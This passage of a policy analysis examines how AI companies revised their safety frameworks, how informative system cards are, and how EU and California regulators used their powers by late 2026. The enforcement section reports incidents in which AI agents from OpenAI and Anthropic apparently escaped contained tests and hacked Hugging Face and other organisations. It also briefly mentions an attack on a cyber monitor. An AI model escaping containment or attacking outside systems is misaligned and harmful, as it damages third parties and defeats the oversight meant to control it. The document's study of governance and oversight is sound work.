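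In March 2025, Meta replaced the file of its first framework without changing the version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, but the replacement covered only those that exceed them. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label, and only Meta's contained material changes.

xAI explained nothing. It had broken its 50% limit on dishonest answers within days of publishing it, and in June 2026 it replaced the limit with a general test of whether a risk is acceptable. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account of this revision or of the three before it. SB 53 had required large developers to justify material changes since January. If xAI counts as a large developer and did not publish a justification somewhere that Zhu missed, it probably broke that rule.

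The dates suggest that competition did more than the law to weaken the pledges. Anthropic broadened its clause for relaxing safeguards in response to competitors in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Both changes came before the EU's duties for these models began and before California passed SB 53. Both companies knew that European rules were coming, so the law may have played some part. But a company worried mainly about fines would have had little reason to tie its safeguards to what its rivals do.

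Microsoft is a clearer case of a law encouraging a company to promise less. It had planned to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, describing the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code both call for a yearly review, so the legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise.

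### Anthropic's training delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pause promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model to improve security and alignment. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

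Version 3.0 did not plainly require any of this. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had the appendix on competitors. But version 3.0 promised delays only if Anthropic had a clear lead or every relevant competitor had strong safeguards, and Amodei's stated reasons were about Anthropic's own security and alignment.

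OpenAI and Anthropic show why a company's conduct is hard to predict from the text of its framework. In July 2026 OpenAI had a written rule to halt development at a threshold, but outsiders could not establish whether it should have applied the rule. Anthropic had removed most of its own rule and then delayed training even though no rule required it. Companies may act on their current view of the danger, regardless of what they have written.

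However, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic can also end a voluntary delay at any time. A written commitment would have let outsiders check whether the company had met the conditions for resuming.

### How Zhu measured silent revisions

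Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure how often companies weaken their frameworks and how openly they do it, which individual examples can't show. The study used every framework version Zhu could find from the twelve developers that had published one, together with each company's own account of its changes. Five of the twelve had published only one labelled version, so the results come from the other seven: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which yielded 710 commitments to classify.

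Zhu codes the changes by matching each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and recording whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments with no counterpart in the old version count as additions. A commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counts as weakened.

A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, how binding it is, who has to act, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Google DeepMind, for example, changed its statement that a model's safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" to say that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". This is a material weakening because "may" is much less binding than "will".

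Zhu then classifies each material change by how much a reader could learn about it from the company's account alone. Meta's new rule for High-risk models was announced, because the changelog gave both the old measure and the new one. Microsoft's longer review cycle was only partly announced, because "adjusting" could mean either more or less frequent reviews. OpenAI reduced its earlier commitment to enable outside research and government access to a discretionary clause, and this change was silent because the changelog did not mention the commitment.

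Zhu calculates two rates:

Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it revised its framework from version 2.2 to version 3.0. In its account of the revision, it announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27.

Strict rate = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 58 ÷ 86 ≈ 0.67

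Lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86 ≈ 0.31

Readers of Anthropic's account could therefore learn what had happened to about a third of the changed commitments. The revision was also unusually thorough. Anthropic left only nine of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 materially unchanged, and weakened, removed or relocated 56 of the other 60. It also added 26 commitments.

Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about this revision, the longest account in the study, and explained in detail why it was giving up the pause promise. But it did not mention that it had stopped keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also did not link its old plans for security audits to the version of them now in the compliance framework. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected the audits to include tests by renowned outside experts. The compliance framework refers more vaguely to regular testing and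 independent review, but California may be able to enforce that wording.

Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked, for five other revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and the redline showed all five material changes. The changelog and version history omitted one of these changes and gave only the general subject of another.

### What companies left out of their accounts

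Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the company, and the four without one were all xAI's. Across the eight, 64% of material changes were silent under the strict standard (252 of 392) and 30% under the lenient one (118 of 392). The table's last column gives the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them.

| New version | Date | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakening share |
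|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft 2026 | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
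| Naver 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

When companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened it 75% of the time (230 of 306 changes, including xAI's). This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of which were in Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would be about 48% of all material changes. The study therefore shows that companies weakened many existing commitments, but not that the frameworks became weaker overall.

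Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The silent share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions, though some of those seven contain very few strengthenings (OpenAI's has two).

The difference almost disappears under the lenient standard, with companies leaving out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings completely. The gap under the stricter standard arises because companies more often named the subject of a weakened commitment without revealing that they had loosened it, as Microsoft did with its reviews. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to conceal the changes, since changelog writers may simply be keener to describe new work.

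### Before and after 1 January 2026

Zhu also split the revisions at the date SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before it (92 of 153 changes) and 67% for the five after it (160 of 239), so companies became slightly less open about their changes. The share of changes that were weakenings, which includes xAI's revisions, fell from 78% to 72%.

Neither change shows the law's effect, because the two groups contain different companies. OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, but Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. With so few revisions, one company's writing habits can change the result.

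xAI published no accounts of its changes, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for it. If all its material changes counted as silent, the overall rates would be 69% before and 72% after, and the gap would shrink from seven percentage points to three. Moving the split to 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties began, widens the gap, with rates of 56% before and 68% after.

A company could also comply with both laws and still score badly. It can justify a modification under SB 53 without listing every commitment it changed, and Zhu counts only public accounts of changes, not changelogs sent only to the AI Office. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction, which would let regulators and auditors see what had changed.

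### How much the results depend on the coding

A Claude model coded the commitments first, and Zhu, the only human coder, reviewed part of its work and settled disputed cases. Zhu had also written the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested. The reliability checks used repeated runs of the same model and two other Claude models. Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, makes Claude. There is no sign that this favoured Anthropic, whose version 3.0 comes out badly, but additional human coders or another company's models would have provided a more independent check.

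The two other models' ratings closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material. They matched much less well on whether a company had announced a change, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the mismatches were between "announced" and "partly announced", a distinction that affects only the strict rate.

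The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed commitments, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent too, so it fell only from 67% to 64%.

The results also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. A company might promise to test its models before training, before release and every six months afterwards, then weaken all three requirements and write only that it has "updated its testing rules". That is one partly announced change if the promise counts as a single commitment, and three if each requirement counts separately. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The 64% figure is therefore most relevant to someone who follows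 a particular commitment, such as a promise to give governments access, and wants to know whether they would learn of a change to it from the company's own account.

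## Whether system cards and model reports became more informative

Some companies published longer system cards in 2026 than in 2025, but the public evidence does not show that reports became more informative across the industry. Companies' scores on two indexes mostly fell, probably in part because the indexes changed their indicators and graders. In both years, readers could rarely repeat the tests a company described, or confirm that it had tested the version of the model they were using.

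A card can be good in one way and poor in another, so it helps to separate four properties:

- Existence: the company published a report on the model at all.
- Timing: people could read the report by the day they could use the model.
- Detail: the company gave enough numbers and enough about its methods for an expert to check its conclusions.
- Verification: someone independent of the company confirmed the results.

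Suppose Heron's developer publishes a card on release day, but the card says only that the model's biological risk is acceptable. Readers can't check that claim. If the developer adds that Heron solved 34 of the 50 problems with its filter switched off, and that trained biologists solved 28 on average, an expert can judge whether the conclusion follows. But readers still have to trust the developer about Heron's score unless an outside group has run the same test.

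SB 53 requires companies to publish a report by a deadline, but lets them keep their summaries short and do without outside evaluators. Any early effect of the law should therefore appear in whether and when companies publish system cards.

The signs are mildly encouraging. In 2025, Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days late, but in February 2026 it released Gemini 3.1 Pro together with a card. That improvement is uncertain, because Google may already have been running the new model inside Deep Think for a week. OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex card on release day, as it had done with GPT-4.5 and o3 before any law required it.

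Some companies still publish very little. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that all but two, Mistral AI and DeepSeek, had published numerical safety results.

### The fall in transparency scores in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of openness, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. IBM's score rose to 95, the highest in the index's three years.

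The two years' scores are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators. They added new ones, for instance on how companies acquire training data, and raised the standard for several old ones. A company that published the same information in both years could have lost points.

They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The exact average for all 13 companies was 40.69, so the average for the nine returning companies can be worked out:

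Total for all 13 companies = 13 × 40.69 ≈ 529

Total for the four newcomers = 32 + 26 + 14 + 14 = 86

Average for the other nine = (529 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49

Leaving out the newcomers cuts the apparent fall from about 17 points to about nine. This correction is rough, because the 2024 average of 58 included five companies that the researchers did not score in 2025.

Companies also cooperated less with the index in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. In the 2024 reports, companies could earn points by disclosing new information, and they disclosed it on an average of 16.6 indicators. Anthropic and Mistral both wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to draft them.

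Some of the decline was real, though. In 2025, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had disclosed in 2024. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

The index is also a poor measure of the laws' effect. Many of its indicators cover topics such as training data, labour and energy, which have little to do with severe risks. The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, when the EU's duties had applied for at most two months and no authority could yet fine anyone under either law.

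Its findings about safety testing are more relevant. Most companies disclosed some tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but gave too little information for others to reproduce the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the answers can get a high score without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

### The AI Safety Index before and after SB 53

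A second index, from the Future of Life Institute, has one edition from before California's SB 53 took effect and one from after. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) uses evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, five months after the law took effect and two months before the EU could issue fines. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on each company and has a panel of experts grade the company from A to F in six areas.

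The winter edition covered eight companies with 35 indicators, and the summer edition covered nine with 37. Each table cell gives the winter grade followed by the summer grade.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, C+ | B, C+ | A-, B+ |
| OpenAI | C+, C | B, C+ | B, B- |
| Google DeepMind | C, C | C+, C+ | C, B- |
| Meta | D, D+ | D, D+ | D-, D+ |
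| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D, D- | D+, F | C-, D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D-, D- | D, F | D+, D |
| xAI | D, F | D, D- | C, D |
| DeepSeek | D, F | D, F | C-, D- |
| Mistral AI | New, F | New, F | New, D- |

OpenAI's overall score hardly changed, from 2.31 to 2.28 on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. The institute gave OpenAI a C in its summer table and a C+ in the accompanying text.

Six of the eight returning companies got lower grades for information sharing, and six got lower grades for risk assessment, which covers the testing companies carry out. Only Meta improved in both. Google DeepMind also improved in information sharing.

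The smaller changes may reflect changes in who did the grading. Eight experts served on the winter panel and seven on the summer one, with six serving on both. Not every expert graded every area, and each grade is the average of the scores given by those who did. If three experts grade an area, and one who would give a company a B is replaced by one who would give it a C, the average falls by a third of a point, which is enough to turn a B into a B-. The drops for Anthropic and OpenAI in information sharing are about that size. xAI's fall from a C to a D is harder to explain this way.

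The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, belong to a different area, so they can affect only the overall grades. But the reviewers may have expected more in summer, because the institute had added summaries of the California, New York and Illinois laws to their material.

The ten "Information sharing" indicators also cover things other than disclosure about models, including lobbying on AI laws, support for a statement against building superintelligence, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. xAI answered the survey in the winter edition but not in the summer one, and Meta did the reverse. This may partly explain xAI's fall and Meta's rise.

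The index therefore shows no sign that SB 53 made the industry as a whole more open in its first five months. It is also too imprecise to show that companies became more secretive, except perhaps those whose grades fell by a full letter.

### How much of a card an expert can check

Transparency scores for the same company can measure very different things. The *Transparency Index* gave xAI 14 points out of 100. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score how complete companies' documentation was, at a total cost of less than $3 for 50 models, and put xAI at about 80%, level with Microsoft and Anthropic. Safety evaluations and critical risks, which xAI's cards discuss, carry 45% of the weight in the automated score. Neither score shows whether an expert could check xAI's conclusions.

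Length is also a poor measure of how informative a card is. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted 122 pages in Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude 4, and Abraham and Bucknall put the later card for Claude Opus 4.7 at more than 200. Anthropic devoted 36 pages of the Claude 4 card to its tests for severe risks and about two to evaluations by outsiders.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, offers a more exact check. It has 28 criteria for what a company should report about a test of chemical or biological capabilities, and it does not require information that would endanger security. The criteria include the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the scores of human experts, and what evidence would show that the company's conclusion was wrong.

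Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to assess three reports from spring 2025. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and then all three settled the differences and asked the companies for objections. Even with partial credit, the reports left out a lot:

- OpenAI's card for o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.
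- Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test.
- Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

The omissions could change what a reader concluded. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. But OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends a version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

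Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and could plausibly have matched them on the other three. The experts' virology scores came from the harder version of that test, so the comparison probably overstates Gemini's performance relative to theirs.

None of the three companies gave a sample question, described in full how it had prompted the model, or specified what result would overturn its conclusion. Their reports were among the most detailed of the time, so a typical report probably disclosed less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that cards for models with downloadable weights often include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but no description of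 how anyone tested it.

All three reports came out before the EU's duties began and before STREAM existed, so they provide a baseline. Only a similar check of later cards could show whether reporting improved. OpenAI's reporting did improve on at least one point. By November 2025, it was reporting results on the harder virology test, and it credited SecureBio's recommendation for the change.

The problem is much wider than biology. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measurement, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the testers allowed in the model's answers. Where both a developer and an outsider reported on the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. Most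 of these models are not at the frontier, so the figures describe reporting across the field more than reporting by the largest companies.

### Two OpenAI cards compared

OpenAI published the system card for one programming model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, six weeks before SB 53 took effect and the card for another, GPT-5.3-Codex, five weeks after. The pair illustrates how a card can gain some details and lose others, but one pair cannot show what effect the law had.

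The comparison focuses on the risk assessments, results and outside testing that SB 53 requires companies to summarise. The table shows how OpenAI covered biology and cybersecurity in November and in February.

| Item | November 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tests | Five | Four of the same five | One dropped |
| Expert scores in the text, for comparison | For four tests | For three tests | One dropped |
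| Treatment of refusals | Explained test by test | General rule, with refusal rates for four models | Added |
| Cybersecurity tests | Three, with their limitations | The same three, with the same limitations | Unchanged |
| Cybersecurity rating | Below High | Treated as High, with reasons | Changed with the model |
| Safeguards | Those for High biology | Those for High biology and High cybersecurity | Added |

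Readers lost little information when OpenAI dropped the fifth biology test, a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had refused every question, so the test did not measure what the model knew.

OpenAI's new explanation of how it counts refusals is useful. It wrote in February that it treats a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 22 wrong and refuses 8, its ordinary score is 70%, but OpenAI would use 78% for the decision. If experts score 75%, the model is below them on its ordinary score but above them on the score OpenAI uses.

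The February card was less informative in other places. In November, OpenAI had written that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, close to the experts' 80%. In February, it wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex performed similarly to the previous model and gave the details only in a chart. It also no longer stated in the text which version of the virology test it had used, the detail that had made o3's result misleading.

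The involvement of outside evaluators is harder to compare. The February card includes findings from the American and British government institutes, among them the British attack on the cyber monitor. But OpenAI was using its safeguards for High cybersecurity for the first time, so the earlier card could not have included attacks on them. The new material followed from the higher rating, and OpenAI might well have published it without SB 53. (The dispute over whether OpenAI had installed every safeguard that rating required is a separate matter.)

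OpenAI made its larger cuts in areas that SB 53 mostly doesn't cover. The February card has no separate sections on general jailbreak tests or harmful images. OpenAI also removed the sections on malware requests and prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads) from the chapter on model-specific risks, and referred readers to the safeguards chapter for more about safety training. It said it was showing only some of its tests for harmful content, and that such conversational tests did not reflect the real risks of a coding model. But it had given the same reason in November and still published the jailbreak and image tests.

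A company might make the same cuts to concentrate on what the law requires, or simply because it was tired of repeating old tests. Either way, the November card already contained most of what California's SB 53 would soon require on biology and cybersecurity, so for OpenAI the law mainly made an existing practice compulsory.

### What outside evaluators can confirm

Outsiders have confirmed few of the results that companies publish. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test in the collection that Reuel and colleagues analysed, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. These differences show why a second measurement is useful, but they don't mean that anyone cheated, since two teams can get different scores simply by prompting a model differently.

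Frontier companies invite outsiders to test models before release. The summer *AI Safety Index* praised OpenAI for the range of its outside testing, but found that almost no company had its own safety evaluations independently reviewed. It also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used the model widely for some time before outside testing was complete, so the tests could not have prevented harm from that early use.

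Companies also control much of what the public learns from these tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on confidential information, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how evaluators should disclose their results or how companies should respond to them. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have not had access to a company's live internal systems. Without that access, they can test a model's answers but cannot easily check, for example, whether the company monitors the copies its own staff use.

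When an evaluator publishes its own results, readers can compare them with the company's system card and see whether the company left out anything unfavourable. SecureBio published its results for a model it had tested before release with the company's biology filter switched off. The model scored above every human expert on SecureBio's written biology tests, though the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. SecureBio has also published the principles it follows in every assessment, citing its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol as a recent example.

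### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Even a detailed and verified system card describes a model at one moment. The company can later retrain the model, loosen a filter or rewrite the hidden instructions it receives with every request. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it materially affects the system's behaviour and the company does not disclose it. Unlike a silent revision, which changes the safety framework, a silent update changes the product.

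Researchers scored nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, on 29 questions about how well outsiders can follow changes after release. The average score was 44% of the available points. Cohere and OpenAI scored highest, at about 63% and 62%, and Meta scored lowest, at 22%. Eight of the nine publish release notes, but only two mark the changes that affect safety.

None of these documents gives an outsider a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines. Developers who pay for access can select a fixed version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which fixed version OpenAI tested, so a researcher who gets a different result cannot tell whether OpenAI made a mistake or changed the model.

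Anthropic comes closest to solving this. It wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run its evaluations on the final released version. But some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but not every score then describes the released model. At the other extreme, DeepSeek used the single name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months.

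Outsiders could look for changes by testing models regularly, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it. It is technically possible to let outsiders check for changes. Replicate, a service that runs other companies' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a researcher can later confirm that the version hasn't changed.

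One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence without rescoring them. The study measures whether outsiders could detect a silent update, not how many occurred. Because the study covers a single period, it cannot show whether companies became more open after the laws took effect.

The gap makes it harder to enforce SB 53's requirement that developers publish a new report for a substantially modified model. If Heron's developer halved the strength of the model's biology filter three months after release, customers would see the same name and card, and nobody outside the company would know to ask whether a new report was due.

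### Whether detail moved into confidential reports

Much of the required paperwork goes only to regulators, especially in the EU, so the laws could have led companies to tell regulators more and the public less.

Suppose an auditor checks for 40 details that a good report should contain. Heron's developer included 20 of them in its public card in 2025. In 2026, it included 16 in the card and 35 in its report to the AI Office. Someone who read only the public cards would conclude that disclosure had fallen by a fifth, even though the regulator now had more information than anyone outside the company had before.

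There are reasons to expect companies to tell the public somewhat less under legal duties. Any published sentence can become evidence in a case about misleading statements, so a lawyer might advise saying less. Companies were also used to telling governments more than they told the public. Reed and colleagues note that several shared many details of their evaluations with national AI safety institutes before the duties began.

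But the law also encourages more public detail. ZwillGen, a law firm, advised developers that they might have to make existing model cards more specific to comply with SB 53. The two OpenAI cards don't clearly support either account, because OpenAI added some details about its methods and removed others.

The most direct evidence would come from the AI Office, which could score each confidential report and its public counterpart against a fixed checklist and publish only the two totals. If the confidential total rose while the public one fell, the company had probably moved detail from its public reports to its confidential ones, whereas a fall in both would mean it was reporting less. The office would need to repeat this over several years, or score the older documents that companies gave to government institutes, because a single comparison would show only that the confidential report contained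 more detail.

Outsiders can look for weaker signs in the redaction notes that SB 53 requires. If more of these notes concerned test results, that would suggest that companies were withholding more from the public. The notes would not show whether companies had left out details that the law never required, such as sample questions.

Researchers could also compare models for which a company must send the AI Office a full report with smaller models for which it does not have to. If the public cards became less detailed only for the first group, the confidential reports would be a likely reason. Independent evaluators might provide another clue by publishing pre-release test results that the company had left out of its card.

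## What regulators have done with their powers

By 6 December 2026, no company was publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission had sent companies formal questions and was reportedly preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. No SB 53 case by California's attorney general had become public.

The first three rows of the table list the possible meanings of "once enforcement arrived", and the last two list the steps that would come next.

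| Stage | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Duties apply | Since 2 August 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 |
| The authority can penalise a breach | Since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 |
| First formal use of a power | 24 August 2026 (requests for information) | None publicly known |
| Formal investigation | Reportedly planned, none open | None publicly known |
| Penalty | None | None publicly known |

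The EU has reached all three, although a request for information is the mildest of its powers. California has reached the first two. New York and Illinois have reached none, because their laws take effect in 2027.

### The year of dialogue

In the year before August 2026, companies had to notify the European Commission when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models. According to the Commission, the AI Office held technical compliance dialogues that year, in which it received information from companies and discussed how they could improve their risk assessments and safeguards. The talks were private, so outsiders can't tell whether any company changed a test or a safeguard because of them.

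The office had few people for this work. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people just before the new powers began. Epoch AI's estimate from May implies that about 18 models exceeded the EU's computing threshold. The unit therefore had about two people per model, and probably has fewer now that companies have released more models, while the system card for a single model can exceed 200 pages.

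### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent companies letters on 24 August that it called "simple" requests for information. Mätzler, the lawyer for providers, found them not as simple as the name suggested. Companies whose models pose systemic risks had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

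The question about theft covers the area where companies scored lowest on their White House pledges. They may have scored low only because they kept their security measures private. The Commission can now find out whether that was the reason, though the public may not learn the answer.

Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the summer's security incidents to information requests sent to "dozens" of companies, which probably overstates how many had to answer questions about safety. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions. She said some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close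 dialogue with them, so a company that cooperated early may have avoided one.

If a company doesn't answer a formal request, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply. Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Before August 2026, a company could give a vague answer in a dialogue without risking a fine.

The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on someone else's model. These should make the office more likely to hear about violations. For example, if Heron's testers had stopped after 120 hours instead of the promised 200, one of them could now report it directly to the office.

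### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's had hacked three other organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report, both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information.

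It isn't clear whether these were new requests. Stanciuc dates them to October, but when Virkkunen described the office's requests that month, she listed the same subjects as in August (security, external evaluation and monitoring). OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have received theirs in the first round. She added that the security questions covered whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by early December.

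On 9 October the Commission also held a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models (the European Commission's page on the panel). The experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article.

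If they are right, this affects which companies face investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies the EU was reported to be investigating, had both disclosed their breaches. A company that hid a similar breach would so far have avoided this scrutiny. Unless the Commission finds incidents that companies have not disclosed, it will mostly investigate the more open companies.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc reports that none had opened by 6 December and that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

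A fine would take longer still, because a company can see the file and respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. These procedural rules took effect on 10 August and appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that fines are the most the AI Office can impose and that it cannot restrict a model. But the Commission's list of its powers includes asking a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell more plausibly objects that restricting a model in Europe might achieve little if people could still get it online.

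### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

The Commission could also lose on a point of law. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet placed on the market or put into service, but this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The OpenAI and Anthropic breaches both happened during tests that were supposed to be contained.

Scannell considers the exemption decisive. In remarks that Bot Mutiny reproduces from Euronews, he said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when it escapes. The Act's definition supports his reading, because putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its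 models to attack Hugging Face.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

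The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it doesn't show that the Commission has the power to, because the official's criterion is the harm the model did, while the exemption depends on whether a company has released the model. The Commission might do better to argue that a model attacking real computers is no longer in a contained test. OpenAI would reply that it never planned a test in real-world conditions.

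The Commission's second argument, which it gave to MLex, is that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market. It said it would decide case by case. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the evaluation company Apollo Research, examines the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

Suppose engineers test Heron on an isolated network in March, and in April the company's legal department starts using it to review contracts. Pistillo thinks the March tests arguably fall outside the Act. The April use is arguably covered, because putting a system into service can include supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". The Act separately exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. A company that used Heron only to help design its next model might try to rely on this exemption.

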